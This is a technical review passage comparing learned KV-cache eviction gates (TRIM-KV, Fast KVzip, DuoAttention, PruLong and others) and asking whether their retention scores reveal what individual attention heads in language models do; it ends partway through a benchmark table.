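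Averaging the scores over all heads hides much of this variety. Words from the problem such as "shop", "walk" and "minutes" had high average scores, as did the marker that opens the prompt, which often serves as a sink. Spaces and punctuation had low averages. Yet one head in layer 27 kept little besides full stops, so a type of token with a low average score can still make up most of a single head's cache.

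Some heads showed a pattern that Bui and colleagues call context switching. In the plots, small dense blocks appear while the model is working through a sentence or a step, then quickly fade when the sentence ends or the subject changes. In the formula, a token's current score depends only on its own retention score and its age, so the end of a sentence can't lower it. Either the gate set the retention scores of the tokens in a block in advance so that the block would fade at about the right time, or new tokens with slower decay pushed those tokens out of the cache.

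Bui and colleagues hypothesize that in heads that retain full stops, a full stop acts as a summary token for the sentence before it. They point out that the tokens a head retains are often scattered through the text rather than grouped in continuous passages. If each of those tokens already contains information from its context, keeping a few of them could be more efficient than keeping whole blocks of text. The plots are consistent with this hypothesis, but also with these heads using full stops as attention sinks.

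The evidence for the other roles is equally weak. A single math problem can't show whether the head in layer 32 would keep numbers in a news story, or what it would keep in a text without numbers. The plots also lack the kind of baseline that Clark and colleagues used for BERT. A math solution contains many numbers and operators, so even a head that kept tokens at random would keep many of them. To call the layer 32 head a number head, we would need to know how far the share of numbers in its cache exceeds their share in the text.

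### Scores that predict attention

In January 2026, Kim, Han and Yun (2026), in *Fast KVzip*, trained gates to predict attention directly, using a task that requires the model to look at everything in the text. They gave the model a passage, an instruction to repeat it, and then the passage again. As the model processes the second copy, its heads look back at the first. The target score of token $j$ in the first copy is the largest attention weight it receives from any position in the set $R$ of repeated tokens:

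$$s_j = \max_{i \in R} A_{i,j}$$

A single large attention weight is enough to give a token a high target. If "river" receives a weight of 0.8 from one position and nothing from the others, its target is 0.8. The gate then learns to predict this number from the vector at "river" alone, so the software can skip the repetition when people use the model. Kim and colleagues trained the gate of each layer separately, on about a million tokens of educational web text. Training took less than an hour on one graphics processor for models with up to 14 billion parameters.

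The gate itself imitates an attention head in miniature:

$$s = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G}\frac{\exp(q_g \cdot k)}{\exp(q_g \cdot k)+\sum_{r=1}^{16}\exp(q_g \cdot k_r^{\text{sink}})+b_g}$$

It computes a short key $k$ from one token's vector, along with a short query $q_g$ for each of the $G$ query heads in the group. Sixteen learned keys, $k_r^{\text{sink}}$, stand in for the other tokens it would compete with, and $b_g$ is a learned offset. Averaging over $g$ gives a single score for the whole group, so a token that matters to only one query head can get a modest score.

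This score doesn't decay with a token's age. The software always keeps the most recent tokens regardless of score, about 4,000 while the model reads a long prompt and 128 while it writes. A head that uses only nearby text can therefore have low scores throughout without losing the tokens it uses.

Kim and colleagues ran the trained gates on English books and code with Qwen2.5-7B-1M, an open model with 28 layers of 4 KV heads each. They shrank the whole cache to 36% of its size, letting heads keep different amounts, and sorted the heads by the share of tokens they kept. Sparse heads kept less than 5%, dense heads kept at least 90%, and medium heads fell in between. About half of all heads kept very little, and most of these were in early layers. Heads in the middle layers tended to keep most of the text.

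The heads also differed in the kinds of token they retained. Sparse heads mostly retained punctuation and line breaks, which Kim and colleagues interpret as a sign that these heads capture summarised information. The Qwen3-4B head that kept full stops showed a similar pattern in a different model, on different texts and with a different training signal. Medium and dense heads mostly retained tokens that were frequent in the source text, and the tokens that dense heads dropped were mostly whitespace.

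However, these lists rank tokens by how often heads kept or evicted them, which favors common tokens in both cases. The comma and the full stop were also among the tokens that sparse heads evicted most. A head that keeps under 5% of a text has to drop most of the punctuation too, so the share of all full stops that it keeps would be more informative. The target is also an attention weight, so a line break that serves as a sink during the repetition gets a high score even if it adds almost nothing.

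The choice of task also changes the scores. Kim and colleagues computed the same maximum attention while the model predicted ordinary text and while it answered questions. Ordinary prediction gave denser patterns than repetition, and question answering gave sparse ones, because the heads attended mainly to the text the question was about. When they trained gates of the same design on each set of targets, those trained on the repetition targets worked best on other tasks. That is a good reason to use repetition targets for compression, but the same head could count as dense or sparse depending on the task used to compute the targets.

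### Ranking all the heads on one scale

TRIM-KV gives every head an equal budget, so the number of tokens a head keeps doesn't show how much memory it needs. *Make Each Token Count* (Bui, Nguyen and colleagues, May 2026) redesigns the gates so that heads compete for a shared budget. Each head still has its own first layers in the gate, but all heads share the final step that produces the score. One capacity loss covers the whole model. The software then ranks the entries from all layers and heads together and keeps the highest-scoring ones.

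The shared step was essential. With it, an 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 solved 51.6% of 304 math problems with images, keeping an average of 256 entries per head. Without it, the model solved 40.1%, about the same as TRIM-KV's 40.8% with equal budgets. Scores from separately trained gates evidently aren't on a common scale, so a researcher can't infer from TRIM-KV's plots that a head with higher scores needs more memory than one with lower scores.

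The rule for ranking also changed. Instead of a token's current score, Bui, Nguyen and colleagues add up its expected scores over the next few steps:

$$G_i(t) = \sum_{s=t+1}^{t+H}\beta_i^{\,s-i}$$

The lookahead $H$ is normally 2. Looking further ahead favors tokens that decay slowly. With an unlimited lookahead, the start token, digit and comma from the earlier example would score about 9,047, 818 and 5.3. Even a brand-new comma would score only 9, far below the 200-token-old digit, so recent tokens would lose their brief protection. The same retention scores can produce a head with or without a window, depending on the lookahead. Raising the lookahead from 2 to 5 also lowered accuracy on the image problems from 52.6% to 46.1% with 1,024 entries per head, but raised it from 33.9% to 38.5% with 64.

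Bui, Nguyen and colleagues plotted how much cache each head received for one of these problems. The entries were concentrated in a small share of the heads, often in the middle layers. The model kept many image tokens at first and far fewer as it moved on to reasoning in words, but many heads kept the markers for the start and end of the image until the end. The researchers suggest that these markers act as compressed anchors for the image. This is the summary-token hypothesis applied to images, and the evidence is again a single example.

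They also measured, without relying on a gate, how long tokens continue to be selected by attention. They ran a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 that accepts images on 98 long dialogues, with the full cache, and recorded which earlier tokens each query head selected. A token counted as alive at a distance of 4,096 if it was among the 256 strongest matches for at least one query that far away or further. In the head they show in detail, 13.8% of tokens were still alive at that distance. The share was about 40% under a looser test that counted every token in the smallest set holding 99% of the attention. Other heads varied widely, from a few that kept selecting distant tokens to many that soon stopped. They found similar declines in Qwen3-4B on 100 math texts.

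This survival measure is the closest thing in these papers to an outside check on learned scores, since it comes from the unmodified model and covers each query head separately. It supports the view that tokens stay in use for a long time in a few heads and only briefly in many others. It can't establish that the gates assign high scores to the right heads without a head-by-head comparison between survival and the gate scores. It also counts attention, so a sink that many queries select will survive until the text ends.

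Bui, Nguyen and colleagues add a theoretical reason for the decay formula. Suppose that whenever a token is useful, there is at least a probability $\epsilon$ that it stops being useful within the next $b$ steps. The chance that it stays useful through $n$ such blocks is then at most $(1-\epsilon)^n$, which is exponential decay with

$$\beta = (1-\epsilon)^{1/b}$$

On this reading, a retention score of 0.999 means the token has about a 9.5% chance of going out of use in any 100 steps. The proof assumes that queries drift in a stable way and that the probability never falls below $\epsilon$. It gives an upper limit on usefulness, and the gates don't estimate $\epsilon$ or $b$, so the percentage is more an aid to intuition than a measurement.

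The paper also argues that many weak matches can take most of the attention from a strong one, because softmax weights must sum to one. If a useful token's logit is 4 points above those of 1,000 irrelevant tokens, it still receives only 5% of the attention. Deleting 900 of the irrelevant tokens raises its share to 35%. A gate can therefore improve the model by evicting tokens that a head does attend to. Its scores would then reflect what the head should have kept, which complicates using them to infer the head's role. The evidence for such improvement is modest. With 1,024 entries per head, the model solved 52.6% of the image problems, compared with 48.7% with the full cache, a difference of 12 problems out of 304. TRIM-KV's reported gain on AIME24 was larger, from 65.5% to 75.8%, but the later paper reports that a reader found a bug in how it combined full-cache results for the same model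 and test.

### A gate trained together with the model

The gates described so far leave the model's weights unchanged. Szilvasy, Faysse and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Pruned Key-Value Attention*, trained the gates and the model together. Their gate gives each token a utility $u$ between 0 and 1 for each KV head. The latest 128 tokens are always available. For older tokens, training adds $\ln u$ to the attention logit, so a utility of 1 changes nothing and a utility near 0 hides the token. In the last part of training and at inference, a threshold replaces this gradual effect and removes entries with a utility below 0.5 once they leave the 128-token window. The utility doesn't decay with age.

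Training uses only the next-token loss, with no reward for a smaller cache. The gates start almost fully open, but many close during training. Szilvasy and colleagues argue that this makes the open gates unusually informative. A closed gate withholds its entry from all later tokens beyond the window, so the gates that stay open should mark the entries that help the model predict text.

The heads came to differ widely in how many older entries they kept. In a model with about 8 billion parameters and 190 KV heads, the median head ended up keeping about a third of its older entries during the gradual phase of training. The middle half of the heads kept between 18% and 47%, the highest kept about 84%, and the lowest kept almost none.

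In a smaller model, with 21 layers of 3 KV heads each, the 18 densest of the 63 heads held 68.4% of the entries that the gates retained. Szilvasy and colleagues predicted that if those heads are the ones that need distant text, a model in which only they can attend to the whole text should do better than one that gives the same access to 18 other heads. To test this, they trained several such models and limited the remaining 45 heads in each to a local window. The table gives the share of retained entries held by each choice of 18 heads and the increase in next-token loss over a model with full attention in every head.

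| Heads that can see the whole text | Share of retained entries | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|
| The 18 densest heads | 68.4% | 0.161% |
| Every fourth layer from the fourth, plus the last | 45.7% | 0.222% |
| 18 random heads | 34.3% | 0.426% |
| Every fourth layer from the first | 8.3% | 0.396% |

The densest heads were the best choice, which is stronger support for a learned role than any of the plots from Qwen3-4B. This result shows that gate scores from one training run can guide the design of another model. The match isn't perfect, since the layout that covered only 8.3% of the entries did slightly better than the random one, which covered four times as many. All the differences are small, and the random layout was a single draw.

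The scores describe the retrained model, which may have adapted to the gates. When Szilvasy and colleagues froze a finished model of the same size and trained only the gates, the gates kept more than 80% of the entries, compared with about 25% in joint training. Most of the sparsity therefore depended on the model adapting to the loss of entries. The gates also kept 83% in joint training when their learning rate was a fiftieth of the usual one. A statement such as "this head needs a third of its cache" therefore holds only for a particular way of training.

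It also holds only for a particular kind of text. The 8-billion-parameter model kept about half of its older entries on short multiple-choice science questions. On the simplest needle-in-a-haystack test, it kept 5% to 7% and still found the needle every time. Most of the text in that test is filler, so low retention there is weak evidence of how much the same heads would keep in a dense argument.

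### Early layers and late layers

The papers report conflicting results about which layers retain the most of the cache. Bui and colleagues found that later layers were sparser than earlier ones in Qwen3-4B. Kim and colleagues found that early layers kept the least in Qwen2.5-7B-1M. The globally ranked example put most of the cache in a subset of heads, often in the middle layers.

Different treatments of recent tokens could explain much of the conflict. Bui and colleagues define a head's sparsity as one minus the average current score over all pairs of a token and an earlier one. By this measure, an early head with a window of a few hundred tokens uses its full allowance and looks dense. Fast KVzip keeps recent tokens without counting them, so the same head needs little else and looks sparse. Both results would then come from early layers that work mostly with nearby text. Szilvasy and colleagues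 found that widening the always-kept window from one token to 128 reduced the share of older entries their gates kept from 60.7% to 25.4%. But Fast KVzip also differs from the work of Bui and colleagues in its models, texts and training signals, so scoring one model both ways would be a better test.

Dividing layers into "early" and "late" may also be too coarse. Two of the layouts that Szilvasy and colleagues tried gave every fourth layer access to the whole text and differed mainly in which layer they started with. The layout that started with the first layer covered 8.3% of the retained entries, and the one that started with the fourth covered 45.7%. In that model, layers only a few steps apart kept very different amounts of text, a difference that a smooth trend from early to late would not show.

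## Whether retention scores describe the model or the gate

Bui and colleagues write that TRIM-KV recovers attention sinks, local windows and summary tokens "without explicit design". This could mean that the patterns come from the language model and the gates only reveal them. But some of the patterns could instead come from the decay formula, the memory limit or the training text, in which case they would appear regardless of what the model's heads do.

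### Windows from a gate that ignores the tokens

If a gate gives every token in a head the same score $\beta$, for any $\beta$ below 1, the software always deletes the oldest token. A gate that has learned nothing about how tokens differ therefore produces an exact local window.

Training also largely determines the value of $\beta$ for such a gate. The capacity loss lowers the scores until they fit within its limit of $M = 256$. Below that limit it has no effect, and the other two losses, which usually favor more context, can raise the scores again. A uniform score should therefore settle near the limit, at $\beta = 1 - 1/256 \approx 0.9961$, with a half-life of about 177 tokens. A plot of this head would show a band that fades over a few hundred tokens, and the engineers' choice of $M$ would set the band's width.

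The scores don't have to be exactly equal for this to happen. The rule deletes the token whose age is largest relative to its half-life, so if half-lives vary randomly by 10%, the edge of a 256-token window blurs by about 10%. In a plot of thousands of tokens, the result would still look like a window.

Several windows in one head are only slightly harder to produce. For scores close to 1, a token's half-life grows exponentially with the output of the gate's network, so one extra unit of output makes the token last 2.7 times as long. The head with several windows is in layer 0, where the gate reads each token's vector before any attention layer has added context, so a token's score depends only on which token it is. The windows therefore mean that the gate sorts the vocabulary into groups, which even a randomly initialized network would do to some extent.

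Other patterns are much harder to explain this way. For a full stop 2,000 tokens back to outlast an ordinary word 10 tokens back, its half-life must be more than 200 times as long, which requires a difference of about 5.3 in the network's output. Small random differences are unlikely to produce such a gap for one kind of token in one head. The head in layer 27 that keeps full stops, the head in layer 9 that keeps the problem statement and the head in layer 15 without a window all suggest that the gates learned something about particular tokens during training.

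Bui and colleagues argue that the decay adds no recency bias beyond the model's own, because it only approximates eviction. But Bui, Nguyen and colleagues write in the follow-up paper that a longer lookahead softens a "local sliding-window and geometric decay bias". Their measurements of the model without gates support this claim of no added bias better. In the head they show in detail, only 3.2% of tokens were still among the 256 strongest matches for any query about 16,000 tokens later. If old tokens fall out of use in most heads, a window may accurately describe a head, even though an uninformative gate would also have produced one.

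A direct test is to compare a learned gate with a window that keeps the same number of the most recent tokens. *The Gating Mechanism of KV Cache Eviction* (2026) describes such a test for a different gate, on Qwen3-8B, with the same budget for each head under both policies. About half of the tokens that the gate kept were in the recent window (52.5% on competition math and 48.4% on software tasks). The model solved 142 of 240 attempts with the gate, 29 with the window and 157 with the full cache, so the tokens outside the window clearly matter, at least for that gate. But the overlap is an average, and some heads could keep only the recent window while others keep almost no recent tokens.

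TRIM-KV's own benchmarks also indicate that its gates, taken together, do more than keep the first and most recent tokens. On the shortest version of Countdown, a number puzzle, Qwen3-4B scored 96.0% with the full cache and 96.5% with TRIM-KV at 2,048 tokens per head. It scored 7.0% when every head kept only the first and most recent tokens. These results can't establish what any single head's retention scores mean.

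### What benchmark scores reveal about faithfulness

If the scores describe which tokens the original model uses, then keeping only those tokens should leave its behavior roughly unchanged. TRIM-KV reports a gain on AIME24 from 65.5% to 75.8%. This is welcome if the goal is to save memory, but it is a problem for interpreting the model, because a system that performs much better than the original is doing something different.

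The gap is probably smaller than it looks, because a reader found a bug in the full-cache results for this model and test. *SeerAttention-R* (2025) offers a rough check. Its gates choose which blocks of the cache to read at each step but delete nothing, and across several models they usually matched the full cache on AIME24 when each step read about 4,000 tokens. Bui, Nguyen and colleagues list a score of 71.0% for this method with Qwen3-4B at that budget. If the full cache does about as well, TRIM-KV's gain shrinks from ten points to about five. With 64 attempts at each problem, a five-point gain would still be larger than random variation between attempts.

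Part of the remaining gain may come from the next-token loss, which rewards predicting the training text whether or not the original model would have predicted it. Without that loss, TRIM-KV scored 72.5%, closer to the estimated full-cache score. Gates trained only to match the original model under a memory limit would be better for interpretation, even if they solved fewer problems.

In one experiment in the follow-up paper, the training text resembles the test more closely. Bui, Nguyen and colleagues trained gates on conversations about images and tested them on separate conversations from the same project. An AI judge gave the gated model 3.79 for accuracy with 512 cache entries per head, against 3.37 for the model with its full cache. The model's weights were the same, so the gates changed its answers only by restricting which entries it could attend to. The gates may have worked partly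 like light additional training on that kind of conversation.

The researchers attribute such gains to irrelevant tokens, which dilute attention in a full cache. They prove that eviction increases the useful tokens' share of attention whenever it keeps a larger fraction of them than of distractors, with each token weighted by how well it matches the query, though this needn't improve the answers. The explanation is plausible and supports using the gates to improve the model, but it makes them less credible as a description of how the model works.

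Large losses are also evidence. The table gives scores on SCBench, a set of tests with inputs of about 128,000 tokens, for a version of Qwen3-4B with 4,096 tokens per head.

| Task | Full cache | TRIM-KV | First and most recent tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking up an arbitrary key | 66.0% | 0.0% | 2.2% |
| Finding a function in a code repository | 53.9% | 3.9% | 3.0% |
| Answering questions in English | 28.8% | 13.7% | 6.8% |
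| Retrieval in several linked steps | 49.6% | 49.2% | 0.0% |

Whatever lets the original model's heads find an arbitrary key leaves no usable trace in the retained tokens.

Bui and colleagues reply that every eviction method struggles when the text can't be compressed, and arithmetic supports them. A cache of 4,096 tokens holds about 3% of such an input, so a method that can't know the question in advance should hold the right entry about 3% of the time and score near 2%. The plain window scored 2.2%. TRIM-KV may have done worse because it keeps scattered tokens, and half a key is useless. Gates can do this task with far more room. Kim and colleagues found that Fast KVzip on Qwen2.5-7B-1M scored 65.4% with 30% of the cache, against 68.2% for the full cache. The score of zero therefore mostly reflects a small budget, though it still rules out reading a head's retained tokens as a list of what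 the head can use.

A test by outside researchers allowed much more memory. *PAGE* (2026) presents a method that checks each text and falls back to the full cache when compression looks risky. The paper applies this method to the released shared-budget gates, on texts of about 4,000 tokens. The method fell back on about 98% of the texts, which raised the average score by 0.233 on a scale from 0 to 1, and by 0.533 on one needle test with several keys. The cache was about 14.5 times as large as with the gates alone, so the comparison was not at equal memory. Still, the result shows that the gates discarded a good deal that the model could have used, even in short texts.

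Accuracy is also a coarse measure of faithfulness, since a model can reach the same answer through different computations. Comparing the model's next-token probabilities with and without eviction is a stricter test. In *The Gating Mechanism of KV Cache Eviction*, the gate kept these probabilities closer to the full-cache model's than the window did on all eight math texts and all eight software texts. A similar comparison for one head at a time would be more useful for interpretation than a benchmark score.

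### Why the gates disagree about depth

TRIM-KV's scores make later layers look sparser, while Fast KVzip finds its sparse heads mainly in early layers. The two methods treat recent tokens differently, which explains part of the disagreement, but their measures, limits and training targets also bias the results in opposite directions.

Bui and colleagues measure sparsity as one minus a head's average current score, which depends heavily on the length of the text. A head that gives every token a score of $1 - 1/256$ has a sparsity of about 0.62 on a text of 1,000 tokens and 0.95 on one of 10,000, although it behaves the same way in both. This doesn't affect comparisons between layers on the same text, but it does distort comparisons with Fast KVzip's share of retained tokens.

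The memory limit matters more, because a head that needs a whole long text can't look dense under TRIM-KV's capacity loss, while Fast KVzip let some heads keep 90% or more. If the heads that need distant text are mostly in the middle and later layers, TRIM-KV's limit would hide heads that Fast KVzip reveals. The shared budget of Bui, Nguyen and colleagues favored the middle layers, which fits this explanation, although they also used a different model.

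Fast KVzip trains its gates to predict how much attention the first copy of a passage receives from the second, and this target understates the importance of early layers. A head that attends only to nearby words finds them within the second copy, so it gives the first copy almost no attention and its targets are close to zero. The head therefore looks sparse, however important nearby words are to it. Kim and colleagues also found that their gates predicted the targets less accurately in middle and later layers than in early ones, so their finding that middle and later layers are dense is less certain than their finding that early layers are sparse.

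Earlier work such as PyramidKV, which gives lower layers more memory, agrees with Bui and colleagues but supports them only weakly. In the follow-up's tests on images and video, a pyramid-shaped budget performed on average about as well as a similar method without one with 1,024 entries per head (73.6% against 73.4% of full-cache performance), and worse with 512 (55.7% against 60.0%).

Both results can be correct about what they measure, but neither supports a general claim that early or late layers are "sparse" unless the claim also includes the budget and how the method treats recent tokens.

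### Training text, budgets and heads that cover for each other

If the scores described only the model, gates trained on different texts should rank tokens similarly. Both research groups trained gates on math solutions and on general text, then tested them on AIME24.

| Gates and model | Training text | 512 tokens per head | 2,048 | 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared-budget gates, Qwen3-4B | Math | 71.2% | 72.9% | 72.9% |
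| Shared-budget gates, Qwen3-4B | General | 36.7% | 63.3% | 68.8% |
| Fast KVzip, Qwen3-8B | Math | 16.7% | 53.3% | 70.6% |
| Fast KVzip, Qwen3-8B | General | 13.3% | 63.1% | 72.7% |

For the shared-budget gates, changing the training text almost halved accuracy at the smallest budget. The model and the test were the same, so the two sets of gates must have differed in which important tokens they kept. At large budgets the difference in accuracy nearly disappears, since both sets can keep most of the tokens that matter. Fast KVzip depends less on the subject of the training text, probably because its gates learn to predict attention during a repetition task. Kim and colleagues compared their gates with TRIM-KV's released gates on one version of Qwen3-4B, and theirs did better, especially on retrieval. One model can therefore have several working sets of gates that rank tokens differently.

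Gates that Bui and colleagues trained on math also worked on Countdown, and in the first paper, gates trained on general text beat the math gates on math problems at a budget of 2,048. The gates have evidently learned something that holds across subjects. But these comparisons measure only accuracy, so they don't show whether the head that keeps full stops after math training would also keep them after training on novels.

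Changing the budget has similar effects. With the small open model Phi-3-mini on LongBench-V2, a set of hard questions about long texts, TRIM-KV scored 34.1% with a 6,000-token cache, compared with 28.8% for the full cache. In the follow-up, it scored 26.1% with a 1,024-token cache. TRIM-KV appears to remove distractions at the larger budget and evidence at the smaller one.

The limit used in training also sets the time scale of the scores. Bui and colleagues report $M = 256$ for their math gates, but the release page for the *TrimKV* software lists 512 for the public math gates. With a limit of 512, a uniform score would have a half-life of about 355 tokens instead of 177. Anyone who repeats the plots with the public gates may therefore find windows that fade half as fast, even though the model is the same.

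Training all the gates together can also make the scores show differences between heads that the original model doesn't have. Suppose two KV heads in the original model both read numbers and operators, and the answer gets worse only if both heads lose the same token. The gates can then save memory by keeping numbers in one head and operators in the other. The plots would show a number head and an operator head, although both heads had the same job in the original model. Training from a different random starting point might swap their labels.

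Bui and colleagues present joint training as an advantage because it lets the scores in different heads work together, which does help compression. They could also reply that the model's weights stay fixed, so a gate can't make a head read numbers if the head's query and key matrices never match them. Any division of labor among heads is therefore limited by what each head can do. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, since many heads can read the same token. Fast KVzip largely avoids the problem because each gate learns from the attention in its own layer and gains nothing from what other heads keep.

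Early gates also affect the scores in later layers, because evicting a token from an early head changes the vectors from which later gates compute their scores. Bui and colleagues marked the retained tokens in an answer that the model wrote with its cache limited to 256 tokens per head. Computing the scores on the same text with a full cache would show how far the late-layer patterns depend on earlier evictions.

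### From gradual decay to deletion

While the gates are being trained, each token's retention weight decays gradually, but in use the software deletes tokens outright. For a head with a uniform score and room for 256 tokens, about 37% of the total retention weight in a long training text belongs to tokens more than 256 positions back, and in use the software deletes all of these tokens.

A strong match can still receive most of the attention after decay. Suppose a name appears 1,000 tokens back in a text of 2,000 tokens, and its logit is 12 points above every other token's. At a uniform score of 0.9961, decay lowers the name's logit by 3.9 points, but the name still receives about 93% of the attention, compared with 99% without decay. Training therefore pushes the gate only modestly to raise the name's score, and a 256-token cache then deletes the name. So a token can have a low score even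 when the head needs it.

*Sigmoid Attention as a Better Substrate for Learned KV Cache Eviction* (Isaac Li, 2026) calls this a "soft-to-hard mismatch" and tests whether it depends on the type of attention. Li compared softmax models about the size of GPT-2 with similarly sized models that use sigmoid attention, which computes each token's weight separately, so the weights needn't sum to one. Sigmoid models with gates predicted text almost as well after deletion as before. They also beat two eviction rules that need no training, at the same cache size, while softmax models with gates did not beat those rules consistently. Softmax may make the switch harder because deleting one token raises the weights of all the others.

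TRIM-KV may face a wider gap than the gates in that study, because it drops the learned weakening and returns to ordinary attention, while Li kept the weakening for tokens that stayed in the cache. However, TRIM-KV's benchmark results already include real deletion, and many of them are good, so the ranking of tokens evidently still works well enough for those tasks after the switch. The scores themselves are less reliable, so it is safer to say that a head keeps numbers longer than words than to say that it needs numbers for 700 tokens.

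### Controls that would separate the two

A gate, like a probe, is a trained network that takes a model's activations as input, and it can learn regularities of its own. The experiments in this table would help distinguish those regularities from the roles of the model's heads.

| Control | Result that would count against a role | Has anyone run it? |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the scores with an equally large recent window | The window works as well | Yes, for a different gate, which did far better than the window |
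| Train the gates again from new random starting points | Heads exchange or lose their patterns | The TRIM-KV papers report no such comparison |
| Train the gates on other text | A head keeps different tokens | Partly: both groups compared accuracy, but not what each head keeps |
| Train gates on a base model with random weights | Similar patterns appear in a model that has learned nothing | The TRIM-KV papers report no such test |
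| Delete the favored tokens from one head only | The model's predictions barely change | Not in the TRIM-KV papers; Szilvasy and colleagues tested groups of heads in another system |

Retraining the gates from new starting points is probably the best first experiment. The *TrimKV* release page provides the training code, and Bui, Nguyen and colleagues needed only 48 GPU-hours to train gates for an 8-billion-parameter model. If five sets of gates all kept full stops in layer 27, head 2, the pattern would be unlikely to be chance. All five could still share a bias from the decay formula or the math text, so the experiment would also have to vary the training text. The test on a random model would then show how much of the pattern the gates can produce from the words alone.

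The most direct test is to delete tokens from one head's cache, which requires no new gates. A researcher would give every head its full cache, delete the full stops from layer 27, head 2, and measure how much the next-token probabilities change. As controls, the researcher would delete the same full stops from other heads and, from the same head, an equal number of other tokens at similar distances. If deleting the full stops from that head changed the probabilities much more than either control did, the retention scores would reflect something the original model uses, although the full stops could be serving as either attention sinks or summaries.

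## Learned gates on whole heads

A retention gate processes each token with a network that has many thousands of weights. Other researchers train a single number for each head, which stays the same for every token and every text. A single number can encode little about language, so its value depends more directly on how the model uses the head, but it doesn't show which tokens the head keeps.

Closing a gate that scales a head's output removes the head, which tests whether a task depends on it. Other gates only limit how far back a head can read, so closing one tests whether the head depends on distant text.

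### Closing heads in a translation model

*Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (Voita, Talbot and colleagues, 2019) studied how many heads a translation model needs by scaling each head's output with a learned gate. The models translated English into Russian, German or French. Most of the work concerned the encoder, which read the source sentence and had 48 heads in 6 layers.

Before training any gates, they identified three roles from attention maps. A positional head gave its largest weight to the same neighboring position at least 90% of the time. A syntactic head found a grammatical partner, such as the object of a verb, clearly more often than a rule that always picks the most common distance. The third role was filled by one head in the first layer of every model, which attended most to the rarest words in the sentence. That head spread its attention widely, so ranking heads by how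 sharply they focus would have placed it low, but another measure of importance ranked it first in its layer.

Voita and colleagues then multiplied the output of each head by a gate $g_i$ and continued training with a penalty on open gates:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{translation}} + \lambda\sum_i P(g_i \neq 0)$$

The sum is the expected number of open gates, and a larger $\lambda$ closes more of them. Since training can't gradually adjust a switch between 0 and 1, the researchers drew each gate at random from a distribution that often gives exactly 0 or 1 but sometimes gives a value in between. By the end of training, almost every gate was either nearly certain to be open or nearly certain to be closed.

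A model trained on film subtitles lost only 0.25 points of BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with human translations, when it kept just 4 of its 48 encoder heads. On WMT, a harder benchmark, 10 heads were enough to stay within 0.15 points of the full model. With 17 heads left, the subtitle model still had heads in all three roles, and the gates on the positional and syntactic heads were the last to close.

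This suggests that heads with recognizable roles matter most, but the researchers had searched for roles mainly among heads they already knew were important. That weakens the evidence, because a closed head without a label may have had a role that nobody looked for.

The encoder's weights also changed as the gates closed. Some functions moved to the surviving heads, and positional heads began to track grammar as well. A surviving head's role in the pruned model may therefore differ from its role in the original. Voita and colleagues froze the decoder, which writes the translation, so that functions couldn't move there. The later methods described below freeze the whole model.

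### Heads that need distant text

Wu and colleagues found retrieval heads from attention weights. *DuoAttention* (Xiao, Tang and colleagues, 2024) instead defines a retrieval head as one that significantly changes the model's output when that head can read only the first and most recent tokens. The remaining heads are streaming heads.

To find out which heads are which, DuoAttention runs each KV head both ways and mixes the results:

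$$o = \alpha\, o_{\text{full}} + (1-\alpha)\, o_{\text{stream}}$$

Here $o_{\text{full}}$ is the output when the head can read every earlier token, and $o_{\text{stream}}$ is the output when it can read only the first 128 tokens and the latest 256. The gate $\alpha$ starts at 1, which leaves the model unchanged. When $\alpha$ is 0, the head can't read the tokens in between.

Most words in ordinary text are predictable from nearby words, so Xiao, Tang and colleagues built a task that depends on distant ones. They hid ten passkeys, each a random sequence of 32 words, in long texts from BookSum, a collection of books, and had the model repeat them at the end. The loss compares the model's final internal vectors with those of the unrestricted model, but only at the tokens where it repeats a passkey. A penalty of $0.05\,\alpha$ for each head pushes the gates toward 0.

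A simplified case shows what the resulting number measures. Suppose that closing one gate completely, with all others open, would add $D$ to the loss, and that the error grows in proportion to how far the gate closes. Training then minimizes

$$D(1-\alpha)^2 + 0.05\,\alpha$$

which gives $\alpha = 1 - 0.025/D$ when $D$ is above 0.025, and 0 otherwise. A head with $D = 0.25$ ends up at 0.9, and one with $D = 0.05$ at 0.5. The gate is thus a compressed measure of how much the output changes when the head loses the middle of the text. If two heads fetch the same passkey, closing either one may barely change the output, so a head can get a low gate because another head covers for it.

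Training ranks the heads, and engineers then choose how many of the highest-ranked ones to treat as retrieval heads, which keep a full cache. Xiao, Tang and colleagues chose 25% for a version of Llama-2-7B, where each query head has its own keys and values, and 50% for a version of Llama-3-8B, where four query heads share them. Sharing alone could explain this sort of difference, because a shared cache has to be complete if any of its four query heads needs distant text. If one query head in six needed distant text, and such heads were scattered at random, about 52% of the groups would contain at least one.

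These shares are much higher than the 3% to 6% of heads that Wu and colleagues identified by their verbatim copying. The two figures measure different things, because the model may rely on distant text for more than exact copying.

In a passkey test, restricting the retrieval heads to the first and most recent tokens greatly reduced accuracy, while restricting the streaming heads the same way had little effect. Xiao, Tang and colleagues also compared ways of choosing the heads in Mistral-7B, using an 8-word passkey in a 30,000-word text. The learned gates clearly beat selection by attention patterns, even though both methods used the same passkey data. This is some of the best evidence that measuring the effect of a restriction identifies heads that attention maps miss. The gates did better partly because they were trained on passkeys, but DuoAttention also had the highest average among the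 compression methods compared on 21 tasks with long natural texts.

The first tokens also mattered during training. The gates identified retrieval heads less well when the restricted version of a head could read only recent tokens. Attention sinks are a likely explanation. Without the first tokens, closing a gate would also remove the head's sink and disturb its output, so a head that needed only the sink could look as if it needed the whole text.

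### Binary gates and ordinary text

A gate of 0.5 lets half of the distant content through during training, but in use the head gets either its full cache or a restricted one. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2025) tried to remove this mismatch with PruLong, which they describe in *Cache Me If You Can*. PruLong mixes full and restricted attention as DuoAttention does, but draws each gate as 0 or 1 with a learned probability, using the same kind of gradual approximation as Voita and colleagues.

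PruLong also replaces the other parts of the training. The gates learn from the ordinary next-token loss on long natural texts, such as books and code repositories, and the model's weights stay frozen. An added term steers the share of restricted heads, $s$, toward a target $t$:

$$\lambda_1(s-t) + \lambda_2(s-t)^2$$

Training adjusts $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ to maximize this term and adjusts the gates to minimize the total loss. The penalty for a gap between $s$ and $t$ therefore grows until $s$ reaches $t$. The engineers decide in advance how many heads will be local by choosing $t$.

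Bhaskar and colleagues compared the methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with 70% of its heads restricted. All scores are out of 100.

| Gates and training text | Recall of exact items | Questions with retrieved passages | Learning from many examples | Travel planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (full cache) | 95.2 | 59.5 | 83.9 | 55.0 |
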